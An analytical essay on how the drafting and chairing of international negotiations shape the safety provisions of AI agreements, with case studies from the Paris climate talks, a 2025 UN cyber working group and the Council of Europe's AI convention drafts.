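# How the drafting process shapes the safety content of international AI agreements

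## How states draft an international text, and what counts as safety content

An international agreement on artificial intelligence is a text in which governments agree how they will develop, use or restrain the technology. It may be a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, or a declaration or resolution, which usually carries only political weight. Since 2022 governments have negotiated texts of both kinds, including a Council of Europe convention, the declarations of several AI summits and resolutions of the UN General Assembly. Someone prepares a first version, delegations go through it line by line, and a chair decides what goes into the next version. During this process, a strong sentence about danger can be weakened or removed.

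Safety content means the parts of an agreement that name dangers from AI or oblige someone to prevent, test for, limit or report them. This includes a duty to report serious accidents, but not a promise to share computing power with poorer countries. A catastrophic-risk provision is safety content aimed at very large-scale harm, such as harm from mass-casualty weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

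### From mandate to adoption

In the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a report on treaty-making, the Secretary-General reviewed some 200 treaties from less than 35 years and could make only one generalisation, that treaties are almost always made in stages. A small body, such as an expert group, a committee or the secretariat, handles the early stages, and a body representing all the likely parties handles the last ones.

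The process starts with a mandate, a decision by an organisation or conference to begin talks on a particular subject. Scientific assessment often comes before the mandate. *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Mace, Mrema and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose first report in 1990 supplied the scientific basis for the UN climate convention. Later in the process, a delegation that dislikes a topic can argue that the mandate does not cover it.

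The next step is the zero draft, the first full text that negotiators receive, before they have agreed to any of it. It may be written by a government, the secretariat (the permanent staff who serve the talks) or an expert picked by a committee. Organisations differ on how early to produce a draft. The International Labour Organization sends governments precisely worded provisions in its very first questionnaire. The Hague Conference on Private International Law usually waits until its experts' second meeting, so as not to narrow the options too early. That caution is sound, because whoever writes first decides which dangers the draft covers, and supporters of a missing clause must then persuade others to add it, while its opponents need do nothing.

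Delegations then give the draft one or more readings, in which they go through the whole text article by article, propose changes and mark what they cannot accept. Policy Commons records that delegates negotiating the UN cybercrime convention spread a second reading over two sessions in January and April 2023, and that the chair then wrote a draft convention with the secretariat's support. The resulting drafts have several names. With a rolling text, the chair reissues one draft after each round with the changes he or she judges acceptable. A single negotiating text, which diplomats associate with the law of the sea talks of the 1970s, replaces all rival proposals with one draft that everyone then amends. In a chair's text, the presiding officer chooses the wording. InforMEA's *Chair's text*, an entry in a UN glossary for negotiators, defines it as a proposal meant to help a meeting reach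 consensus.

In the UN General Assembly, the drafter is usually either the member state that sponsors the resolution or co-facilitators, who are ambassadors appointed by the Assembly's president to run consultations. Drafting can move quickly. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank that follows UN talks, published the co-facilitators' timetable for resolutions on the UN's economic and social bodies (IISD, 2026). They planned to circulate a first revision on 11 May and a second on 22 May, hold a reading of each one week later, and have the Assembly adopt the result in late June. A small mission would have had one week each time to notice that a sentence had been removed.

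Negotiators tend to send the hardest points to a closed drafting group. In one UN negotiation on disability, only official delegations could attend the group's meetings, and four revised texts appeared between 13 September and 30 October, according to the United Nations' *Drafting Group* notice. The powers of drafting bodies vary widely. The law of the sea conference forbade its drafting committee to reopen questions of substance, while other conferences have given such committees the whole job of turning discussion into text.

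All the delegations reconvene for the final session, often with ministers present and the host government presiding. By then most of the text is settled. For the environmental treaties that the United Nations reviewed, the final conferences made relatively few changes to the drafts they received, so a clause dropped earlier was unlikely to return. Once the text is adopted, states still have to ratify it, and some treaties cannot enter into force without particular states. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, needed ratification by 55 parties, including developed countries that accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Such requirements give a chair reason to keep the large states content while the text is still open.

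### Brackets, consensus, silence and the package

Square brackets mark words that negotiators have not yet agreed. A draft might read "Parties [shall] [should] test their most capable models before release", and the talks then consist largely of deciding which bracketed word to keep. Mace and colleagues warn newcomers that a delegation that keeps quiet about a passage has in effect accepted it. They also note that a negotiator can hold up a lot of text with little effort by putting several paragraphs inside one pair of brackets.

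Consensus means adoption without a vote when no state formally objects. If 150 delegations want to ban a weapon and one objects, the chair cannot declare the ban adopted. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the General Assembly distinguishes consensus from unanimity, which requires every state present to vote the same way. Under consensus, a government can let a text pass even if it dislikes it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a treaty conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, and the law of the sea conference could vote once it had exhausted every effort at consensus. But disarmament bodies have tended to insist on consensus for everything, which matters for AI because the clauses on catastrophic harm most resemble arms control.

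Under a silence procedure, a chair circulates a draft and treats it as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. The General Assembly used this procedure heavily in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person, and set deadlines of at least 72 hours. Muhammad-Bande (2020), then the Assembly's president, sent members a Secretariat paper on what would follow an objection: more consultations and perhaps a revised draft, or a vote if consensus was clearly out of reach. In a forum that cannot vote, an objection can lead only to more consultations.

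Under the package rule, nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Delegates may settle a clause on testing in the first week and find it open again in the last because a dispute over money is unresolved. The rule lets states make concessions early without fear that others will accept them and give nothing in return, but it also makes every clause something to trade. UNEP's *Multilateral Environmental Negotiator’s Handbook* (2023), written for delegates to environmental talks, advises that the fate of an issue may depend more on the overall balance of the deal than on the issue's merits. A safety clause is therefore in a weak position if no delegation counts it among its own gains.

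### What the words oblige a state to do

In a treaty, "shall" and "must" create a duty, "should" gives advice, and "may" leaves the state free to choose. Qualifiers can weaken a duty. A party that "shall endeavour" to do something has promised only to try, and "as appropriate" or "to the extent practicable" lets the party judge whether the duty applies. "Takes note of" is weaker than any of these. According to the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a resolution that "takes note of" a report on AI risk does not endorse anything in it.

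Diplomats take differences in wording seriously. At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, the text that the French hosts presented as final used "shall" in the sentence on developed countries' emission cuts. The United States would not accept this, partly because a binding target might have required Senate approval, and the word became "should" shortly before adoption.

Placement matters as well as wording. The articles of a treaty, or the "operative" paragraphs of a resolution, contain the commitments. The preamble, the opening series of "recalling" and "recognising" clauses, creates no obligation, although lawyers use it to interpret ambiguous articles. An annex is binding if an article obliges the parties to follow it. Some annexes are central to a treaty, such as the appendices to the convention on trade in endangered species, which list the protected animals and plants. Others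 contain optional guidance. A General Assembly resolution does not bind member states, however strong its verbs, except on budget matters.

### What a clause on catastrophic risk would contain

A complete provision would need to recognise the danger, set a prohibition or threshold, provide for verification, and include a rule for updating the rest as the technology changes. Negotiators have a shared reference for the dangers in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 nations support, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026). The report, as IISD summarises it, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, including possible loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control; and systemic risks, such as effects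 on jobs and human autonomy. Catastrophic-risk provisions draw mainly on malicious use and loss of control.

No government has put forward a treaty with all the parts, but private authors have published some. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The fullest example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with present methods to lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles with commentary, written for a coalition led by the United States and China.

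In the preamble of the draft agreement, the parties declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Article I prohibits them from developing or deploying superintelligence, or permitting activities that materially advance toward it. The definition of superintelligence covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is hard to apply in advance because nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, which inspectors can measure. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need approval and monitoring. Under the definitions, anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so the other parties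 don't have to prove intent.

Verification relies on the chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors must sit in a declared facility open to inspection, and each party has 120 days to bring its clusters into such facilities. This limit fits the agreement's computing thresholds, since 16 H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second and would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban in roughly two years. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve each monitored run in writing. In an emergency, the head of a technical body may change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that fundamental amendments need consensus in that council and that a conference reviews the whole agreement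 every three years.

The draft shows what a complete provision looks like, but it is much less useful for predicting what states would accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and call their numbers guesses. The ban would already have covered models near the frontier in August 2025. No one has negotiated the text, and a two-member council avoids most of the difficulty that 190 delegations would bring. Even so, either member could let an emergency tightening expire by withholding its consent.

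### Five ways to lose a provision

Suppose the zero draft of an AI agreement contains this invented clause: "Each Party shall test every general-purpose AI model for its capacity to help make mass-casualty weapons, and shall block the release of any model that fails." Negotiators can get rid of it by deleting it, or in four less visible ways.

| Way of losing it | What the next draft contains |
|---|---|
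| Deletion | Nothing; the later articles move up a number |
| Weaker verbs | "Each Party should endeavour, as appropriate, to test general-purpose AI models for their capacity to help make mass-casualty weapons." |
| Narrower scope | "Each Party shall test every general-purpose AI model that its own ministries develop for its capacity to help make mass-casualty weapons, and shall block the release of any model that fails." |
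| Move to the preamble or an annex | In the preamble: "Recognising the value of testing AI models for their capacity to help make mass-casualty weapons," |
| Postponement | "The Parties shall consider rules on the testing of general-purpose AI models at their third conference." |

Narrower scope is the easiest change to miss, because the sentence keeps its "shall" and looks almost the same but no longer covers any private developer. Mace and colleagues warn delegates against defending a single strong verb while losing what it governs. Postponement can look like a rule for updating, but an updating rule keeps a duty in force in the meantime and gives someone the power to change it. By that standard, the MIRI draft postpones a little, since it leaves the definition of an AI chip and the details of monitoring to annexes that have yet to be written.

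A loss here means a loss of wording, which does not necessarily make the agreement worse. An agreement that says "should" and includes the largest emitters may do more than one that says "shall" without them, and negotiators made that trade in Paris. The same could be true for AI, since a few countries host most of the leading developers. However, when the text says only "should", other governments cannot claim a breach if a state does nothing.

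### What drafts leave out

Comparing two successive drafts shows which words changed, but it is much harder to find out who asked for a change and what they conceded in return. The United Nations noted that organisations keep records of formal meetings but not necessarily of expert groups or of closed and informal meetings, where much of the bargaining happens. In New York, the most informal sessions, which diplomats call "informal informals", have no records or interpretation. Some facilitators circulate compilation texts that name the state or bloc behind each proposal, which a chair's clean revised draft does not. When a compilation text becomes public, it is the best evidence available.

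Even for the heavily reported Paris talks, it remains partly unclear why "shall" became "should". The New Daily (2015) reported that earlier drafts had contained "should", that "shall" had appeared in the final version for unknown reasons, and that American lawyers noticed it. TWN's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), from an advocacy network close to developing countries, cited unnamed sources who said the United States wanted the word changed and the French presidency made the change as a "technical correction" instead of letting the matter come up on the floor. E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* reported that a clerk read the change out to delegates in a list of typographical errors. The first two accounts agree on the final word and on who wanted it, but they disagree on whether the presidency was fixing a mistake or granting a request, and the drafts alone cannot settle that.

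## What a chair can and cannot do with a draft

France could turn "shall" back into "should" in Paris because a French minister chaired the conference. Formally, the chair of a UN conference has little power over the text. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) note in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* that under the UN's rules of procedure, a chair opens and closes meetings, rules on points of order, proposes time limits for speakers and announces decisions. According to the United Nations' guide *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, a committee is not in session until the chair says so. But the standard rules do not entitle a chair to write a compromise and expect delegations to work from it. Chairs who do this rely on the delegations' consent, and researchers have tried to explain why delegations give it and how much chairs can achieve with it.

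### Why states give a chair control

Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that states hand control of procedure to a chair because talks among equals tend to fail in three ways. The agenda can become unmanageable, the parties can hide what they would accept, and the group can have no one to speak for it to outsiders. The chair therefore manages the agenda, acts as a broker and represents the group.

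Talks need a managed agenda partly because so many people attend. The reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted nearly 23,100 government officials at the Paris climate conference, and someone had to decide what they would discuss and when. When states vote, the order in which they consider drafts can also decide the result. Suppose three states choose by majority among drafts X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so each draft loses to one of the others. If the chair puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, Z wins. Whichever draft the chair holds back until the end will win. In talks that run on consensus, control of the agenda matters mainly because it determines which topics get enough time.

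Brokerage matters more for the wording of a treaty. A delegation has good reason to hide its real limits, because if it admits that it could accept mandatory testing of AI models, the others may take the concession and give nothing in return. When every delegation hides its limits, the talks can collapse even if there is a text they would all have accepted. A chair who hears each delegation's limits in private can write that text without revealing who conceded what.

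These tasks give the chair private information and control of procedure. The chair usually knows the delegations' real positions better than any one delegation does and can call on the secretariat's technical and legal experts. The chair also influences how often the group meets, in what format, and whether it works from rival proposals or a single text. Tallberg expects chairs to use these advantages for themselves as well as for the group. In his account, a chair helps the states reach a deal that cannot be improved for one state without making another worse off, and among such deals it picks the one closest to its own preference. In a book on the European Union, Tallberg (2009) found that governments holding the EU's presidency had used the office in both ways.

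Tallberg also sets out a rival view, in which chairs restrain themselves because they believe a chair should be neutral and would otherwise lose the delegations' trust. Outsiders can't easily tell which view is right, since a self-interested chair would also want to look neutral. States can also guard against bias by choosing a chair from a country with moderate or weak views on the subject, or by appointing co-chairs who watch each other.

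### The one-text method

Mediators use a method closely related to the single negotiating text. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, called it the one-text method and promoted it, and Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist also at Harvard, analysed it in the early 1980s. The mediator asks each side about its interests, writes a rough draft and asks both sides only to criticise it. The mediator keeps revising the draft and collecting criticism until any further change would help one side only by hurting the other, then asks both sides to accept or reject it. American mediators worked this way at Camp David in September 1978, when they took Egypt and Israel through about 23 drafts in thirteen days.

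The method makes compromise easier because negotiators can criticise someone else's draft without conceding anything. Proposing a compromise themselves would weaken their stated positions, as Walker and Biedenkopf note. The mediator also learns a little more about their limits from each round of criticism.

Delegations at a treaty conference readily accept a compilation of their own bracketed proposals, but it does little to bring their positions closer. A chair's text moves the talks faster, though delegations may reject it. The choice greatly affects safety content, because a compilation keeps a strong clause in brackets beside weaker alternatives, while a chair's text keeps one version and drops the others.

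### A worked example

Suppose the strictness of an AI agreement runs from 0, which means no agreement, to 10. Five states want texts at 9, 7, 6, 4 and 1. Each accepts any text at least as close to its preferred level as 0 is, so it accepts nothing more than twice as strict as the text it wants.

| State | Text it wants | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 (the whole scale) |
| B | 7 | 10 (the whole scale) |
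| C | 6 | 10 (the whole scale) |
| D | 4 | 8 |
| E | 1 | 2 |

Under consensus, the chair can only choose a number from 0 to 2, because E refuses anything stricter. All five states prefer 1 to any lower number, so a competent chair will not go below 1. The states disagree about the range from 1 to 2. A chair from E would write 1 and a chair from A would write 2, so the chair's preference moves the text by one point out of ten.

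If E leaves the talks, the ceiling rises to 8, which is D's limit. The sensible texts then run from 4 to 8, and who drafts the text matters much more. The ceiling is also 8 under a rule that lets four of the five states adopt the text.

The chair can also link issues. Suppose E would gain something on another subject, such as access to computing power, that is worth 3 points to it. E would then tolerate a text 4 points from its wish instead of 1, so it would accept texts up to 5 instead of 2. A move from 2 to 5 brings the text 3 points closer to what A, B and C want and 1 point closer to what D wants, which gives them a reason to provide E's benefit. Fear of blame has a similar effect. Even without that benefit, E will accept texts up to 3 if it expects to lose 1 point in reputation by wrecking the talks.

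A chair therefore chooses within the range that states will accept, and can widen that range only by linking issues, changing the decision rule or changing who takes part. The example leaves out persuasion, though real delegations sometimes change their minds about what they want. A, B and C accept everything on the scale, so a chair who mainly wants an agreement need not bargain with them and will probably spend the time on E. A could threaten to reject any text below 3, arguing that a weak agreement gives false reassurance. But if E holds to its limit of 2, no text satisfies both, and the talks fail.

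### Chairs who tried to widen the range

*Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2011) examines four UN cases in which a chair pushed for a particular result even though the group worked by consensus or unanimity. It compares the chairs' mandates, their resources (private information and political support) and the constraints that states had placed on them.

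The United States and the Soviet Union succeeded as co-chairs of the committee that negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1965 to 1968, and they had a monopoly on drafting. When the states without nuclear weapons planned their own conference, where they might have agreed on a common position, the co-chairs sponsored a General Assembly resolution that asked for a finished draft by 15 March 1968. They then tabled advanced versions without really negotiating them, and offered some concessions shortly before the deadline. Any state that refused so late would have been blamed for the failure. None rejected the draft, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty by an overwhelming majority.

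In 1997 the Malaysian ambassador who presided over the General Assembly tried to change the decision rule for enlarging the Security Council, after discussing enlargement with 165 of the 185 member states. He proposed taking the first two of three steps by a two-thirds vote of the members present, instead of the two-thirds of all members that an amendment to the UN Charter requires. The permanent members liked the idea, as did candidates for new seats such as Germany and Japan. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, feared that it would split them and accused him of exceeding his mandate. His working group decided by consensus, so this opposition blocked the plan.

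The Malaysian ambassador probably knew the members' positions as well as anyone, but he still failed. Blavoukos and Bourantonis conclude that political support matters most. The superpowers had that support in the 1960s, but the law of the sea committee chair whose seabed text delegations rejected in 1977 did not. Blavoukos and Bourantonis picked their four cases because the chair had been assertive, so we cannot infer from them how often chairs succeed. They also concede that they could not measure the value of private information, because delegations had shared it informally behind closed doors.

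### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

The UN climate conferences are the closest thing to rerunning a treaty conference with a different chair, because largely the same states negotiated the same subject by consensus under three different hosts between 2009 and 2015.

In Copenhagen in 2009, the Danish hosts prepared a compromise in private with a small circle of countries. Someone leaked a version to *The Guardian* on the second day, and many delegations thought it favoured the United States. When the Danes offered a compromise text in the second week, delegations rejected it before seeing it. An experienced negotiator told Walker and Biedenkopf that the proposal was balanced and realistic but nobody trusted the Danes by then. A member of the Danish team thought the parties would probably have accepted it, although the Danes have an obvious reason to think so.

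About 28 leaders then tried to write an agreement, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa finished it in private. The Danish prime minister presented the result at 3 a.m. and wanted to give the conference an hour to read it, according to a case study from the Harvard Kennedy School. He also called for a vote, although the conference decides by consensus. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela objected, and the conference took note of the text instead of adopting it.

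A year later in Cancún, the Mexican hosts repeatedly said there would be no Mexican text. They let any delegation join the small meetings and asked ministers from rich and poor countries to lead consultations on the hardest issues. On the last day, the Mexican foreign minister did release a compromise text, and delegates gave her a standing ovation. The slogan was evidently more about how the text would be developed than about whether the chair would write one. Only Bolivia objected, and the minister ruled that there was a consensus anyway.

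For *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) interviewed 55 negotiators, UN officials, organisers and observers about the Copenhagen and Cancún conferences. All of them said that the Copenhagen process lacked transparency, and 97 percent called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76 percent said that the process was transparent, 87 percent said that it was inclusive, and 95 percent supported the Mexican foreign minister as president. But the interviewees whom Monheim quotes spoke in 2011, when everyone knew which conference had failed, and this may have influenced their answers. Hindsight may also have influenced the government statements in an analysis that Tørstad (2026) cites in *How France Delivered COP21*, where criticism of Copenhagen's procedures outnumbered praise by nearly four to one.

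France had studied Copenhagen before it hosted the 2015 conference in Paris. Its officials held short meetings with every delegation, mainly to listen, and kept track of each country's red lines. They asked the Venezuelan negotiator who had protested most dramatically in Copenhagen to lead work on the preamble. At the end of the first week, delegations could continue from a compilation of all proposals or from a "bridging text" with compromise wording by the French and the facilitators they had appointed. Delegations chose the bridging text, which was unusual in the climate talks. They even let the French move all business behind closed doors for the last two days, which they had not let the Danes do. Walker and Biedenkopf, citing Joanna Depledge's 2005 study of the climate negotiations, note that small closed meetings let delegations explore solutions at less risk.

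Walker and Biedenkopf attribute the contrast to trust. From 31 interviews and other records, they conclude that delegations judged the French competent, impartial and well disposed towards them, and so let them mediate. Interviewees described the process as transparent even though the French kept key breakthroughs secret until the end, so the interviewees may have been describing their confidence in the French more than what they could see.

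Tørstad stresses that the French built the text from the bottom up, with new drafts every morning that countries could recognise as partly their own. Walker and Biedenkopf report that the French chose the more ambitious of two options whenever they could. One interviewee said that the presidency could have settled for a "low equilibrium" but went for a high one. The two accounts are compatible if the French took most of their phrases from the states and decided which ones to keep.

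The "shall" on developed countries' emission cuts in the draft Paris Agreement went beyond what the United States would accept. Lederman (2015) recounts in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that the US State Department had told the Senate two months earlier that it did not seek binding targets, and that Secretary of State John Kerry made changing the word a condition of American support. The French reportedly worried that reopening the text would lead India and others to demand changes too.

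According to Walker and Biedenkopf, the main bloc of developing countries at first refused the softer word "should", and Chinese delegates helped to mediate. The French treated the change as a typographical correction, so they did not have to reopen the session. Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement* quoted the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of the Congo as saying of this explanation that "nobody's buying that". Third World Resurgence, a magazine sympathetic to developing countries, reported that some of their delegations disliked the change but kept quiet in the jubilant hall. Washington still would not accept "shall", but trust in the French helped them replace it without giving everyone else a chance to renegotiate.

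### The objection from interests

A sceptic can reply that Paris succeeded because what governments wanted had changed by 2015. The United States and China had issued a joint declaration on climate change in November 2014, and renewable energy had become much cheaper. Negotiators had also stopped trying to assign targets centrally and let each country set its own, which made the deal easier to accept whoever chaired the talks. *Making the Paris Agreement*, by Allan, Roger and colleagues, attributes the outcome to a combination of conditions, including scientific knowledge, the mobilisation of non-state actors, and coalition-building. Walker and Biedenkopf accept most of this and claim only that a trusted chair was one of several necessary conditions.

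Monheim's comparison of the Copenhagen and Cancún climate talks gives a better answer. The two were only a year apart, the interests and the distribution of power had hardly changed, and the major powers had already backed the compromise in Copenhagen. *The 'power of process'* (2016), a journal article in which Monheim restates the argument, credits much of the difference in outcome to how the hosts and the UN managed the talks.

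This is the strongest evidence we have that chairing matters, but the two conferences differed in other ways. Monheim acknowledges that the Copenhagen failure raised the pressure to agree, since small countries feared that the great powers would abandon the UN and decide among themselves. In the terms of the worked example, 0 had become a worse outcome. Delegates in Cancún could also reuse the compromise that leaders had worked out the year before. Good management seems to have helped reduce the objectors from five to one, but the Mexican chair still had to overrule Bolivia, so the conference did not reach consensus in the strict sense.

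A chair can still only secure a text that states find acceptable. Monheim says that even a perfect process cannot persuade states to act against their interests. In Global Policy's *Book Review* of Monheim's longer study, the reviewer agrees that management can make the difference between success and failure where states decide by consensus and their interests overlap only narrowly. I expect talks on catastrophic AI risk to meet both conditions. A skilful chair might then rescue a clause that the reluctant states could accept, but not one that they reject outright.

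### The UN cyber group of 2025

In a recent UN negotiation on cybersecurity, the chair chose what to give up. The working group on the security of information and communication technologies was open to all member states and worked by consensus. In July 2025 it met for the last time to finish a report and design a permanent successor body. Shortly before the meeting ended, the chair, Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, cut the draft from 45 pages to 28.

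According to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a report on the session of 10 July, the chair apologised for circulating the new version late. Delegates had asked for a shorter document, but this version also reduced the specialised groups planned for the successor body from five to two and removed the group on international law. Nigeria, speaking for the African states, regretted the loss of four years of discussion. Tunisia, on behalf of the Arab states, asked for the international law group to be restored. Egypt warned that the new structure would disadvantage developing countries without teams of advisers.

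Gafoor explained that some states had declared red lines and others had made "very specific objections". He took responsibility for the deletions, saying "mea maxima culpa", and said he had made them to reach an overall balance. Delegates had little time to argue because the UN's budget cuts ruled out any extension past six o'clock the next evening, and he intended to issue the final version that night and put it up for adoption in the morning. The group adopted the report with two specialised groups, neither of them on international law.

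Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* compares the drafts and shows other changes that directly affected safety content. The report no longer calls for the "exclusively" peaceful use of these technologies. It omits proposals for oversight of commercial spyware, although it still calls for "meaningful action" on the issue. The paragraph on AI and quantum technology became shorter but still mentions large language models. States postponed a UN fund to help poorer countries build their defences.

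The debate gives some clues about who objected to what. The United States and Israel had warned against dwelling on the risks of new technologies, and the EU did not want to duplicate AI work being done elsewhere. Iran said the group had not fully discussed safeguards for spyware. But the chair did not publicly match each deletion to an objector, so we can often only guess which objection led to which deletion.

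The African and Arab groups had wanted more but did not block the report when they got less, much as A, B and C would in the worked example. Deleting what a determined objector will not accept is often the quickest way to reach consensus, and the chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons has also deleted contested passages. Gafoor took the blame for his cuts, so the states that had demanded them did not have to defend them.

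## The Council of Europe's AI convention, 2022 to 2024

The Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, on 17 May 2024. The organisation has 46 European member states, is separate from the European Union and is best known for its human rights court in Strasbourg. Five versions of the treaty are public, from the chair's first proposal to the final wording, so we can date most changes to its safety content to within a few months. For some changes, written comments from governments also show who was unhappy with the earlier wording.

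### Who took part

According to the explanatory report published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the organisation's decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, told a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to write a framework convention, which is a treaty of general duties that later instruments can add detail to. The convention had to be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, be "conducive to innovation" and contain "general common principles".

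Eleven states from outside the organisation joined the talks: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part. The European Commission represented the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

Most EU members stayed out of the early bargaining, because the Commission wanted to finish the EU's own AI Act first. In *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the civil liberties group Statewatch cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the Commission wrote to EU governments in August 2022 telling them to stop negotiating. The Council of Europe had scheduled a first reading of the zero draft for the committee's plenary that September. Global Partners Digital (2022) reported that the Commission asked for more time at that meeting, which in effect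 barred EU members from negotiating individually. The Commission received its own negotiating mandate in November.

This probably explains why so few governments commented on the zero draft. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Statewatch later published, contains comments from only seven member states (Andorra, Azerbaijan, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) and one observer state, Japan, but none from the United States.

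The talks then moved into a closed group. According to the Council of Europe's (2023) report of the committee's January 2023 meeting, the committee had decided at its second plenary to set up a drafting group of "potential Parties" that would report to the plenary. Statewatch quotes a different account from Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the United States had asked for the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. They said that the committee had taken no formal decision, and that the secretariat had written the American proposal into the minutes as if the committee had adopted it. No public evidence settles which account is right.

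Non-governmental organisations could still attend the plenaries but not the drafting group, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. *The CoE Convention on AI*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), objects that non-member states sat in the group while civil society did not. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) argues that the closed group contradicted the committee's own terms of reference. When observers asked for access, the chair said that openness mattered and invited the voting members to consider revising the decision, but the group stayed closed. As a result, the public record shows what each reading produced but very little of what delegations said in it.

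### Five versions and a set of asterisks

The committee's chair proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 30 June 2022. After receiving comments, the chair rewrote it as the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January. A first reading of that text produced the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. The Council of Europe (2023) published the outcome of the second reading on 18 December. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the committee finished the text in March 2024, two months before the ministers adopted it.

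In the July 2023 draft, an asterisk marks each provision that the chair had written with the secretariat's help and the committee had not yet discussed. Of the 34 articles, 21 have an asterisk in the heading, including all of the first 16, which cover the definition of AI, scope, principles, remedies and risk management. The unmarked articles mostly concern non-discrimination, the conference of the parties and formalities such as accession and withdrawal. After one full reading, the states had provisionally agreed on much of the treaty's institutional and procedural provisions but hardly any of its substance, which the chair had redrafted.

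The asterisks make this draft more informative than an ordinary chair's text, in which agreed words and the chair's own words look the same. But they do not show what each delegation had asked the chair for.

The table compares five provisions across the versions. The first three columns give the chair's wording, and the last two show what the states kept or changed.

| Provision | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Adopted, May 2024 |
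|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety principle | Parties "ensure" adequate safety, security and robustness requirements | Same duty, "in accordance with its domestic law" | "Appropriate measures to ensure" such requirements | Whole article in brackets, with a weaker alternative inside | Measures "as appropriate" to "promote the reliability" of AI; no mention of safety |
| Moratorium or ban | Outright bans on some uses; power to ban others | No outright bans; power to ban certain applications | "Mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | Same words, in brackets | Each party "shall assess the need" for a moratorium or ban |
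| Risk management and testing | Common method in an appendix; "all necessary" safeguards; no testing before first use | National guidance; "sufficient" safeguards; no testing before first use | Eight requirements, including testing before first use "if appropriate" | Same list, in brackets | Seven requirements, including testing "where appropriate" before first use and after significant changes |
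| Private companies | Covered, with extra duties and bans for public bodies | Covered, with a separate chapter for public bodies | Scope does not distinguish public from private | Three rival options | Parties "address risks" from companies under the treaty's rules or by "other appropriate measures" |
| Exemptions | National defence | National defence | Some research; security and defence only as grounds for exceptions to the principles | Rival texts on security and research; a proposal on defence | National security, national defence, and research on systems "not yet made available for use" |

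### From safety to reliability

The zero draft obliged parties to "ensure" that adequate requirements for safety, cybersecurity and robustness were in place for the design, development and application of AI systems. Japan called this clause, among others, too ambitious and hard to implement, but the chair kept it. In January 2023 it became a separate article titled "Principle of Safety", and by July it had been renamed "Safety, security and robustness". The duty had softened a little by then, requiring parties to take "appropriate measures" to ensure the requirements, but it still concerned safety.

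In the second reading, the states put the whole article in brackets and changed its heading to "Reliability and trust". They also added a bracketed alternative, under which parties would promote reliability, safety and trust through measures that "could include" requirements. The adopted article follows this alternative and weakens it further. Each party "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote the reliability" of AI systems, and these measures could include requirements on "adequate quality and security". The article was therefore weakened in the third reading, through a weaker verb and a narrower scope. Every version contains the word "shall", but a government could now plausibly comply by supporting work on technical standards.

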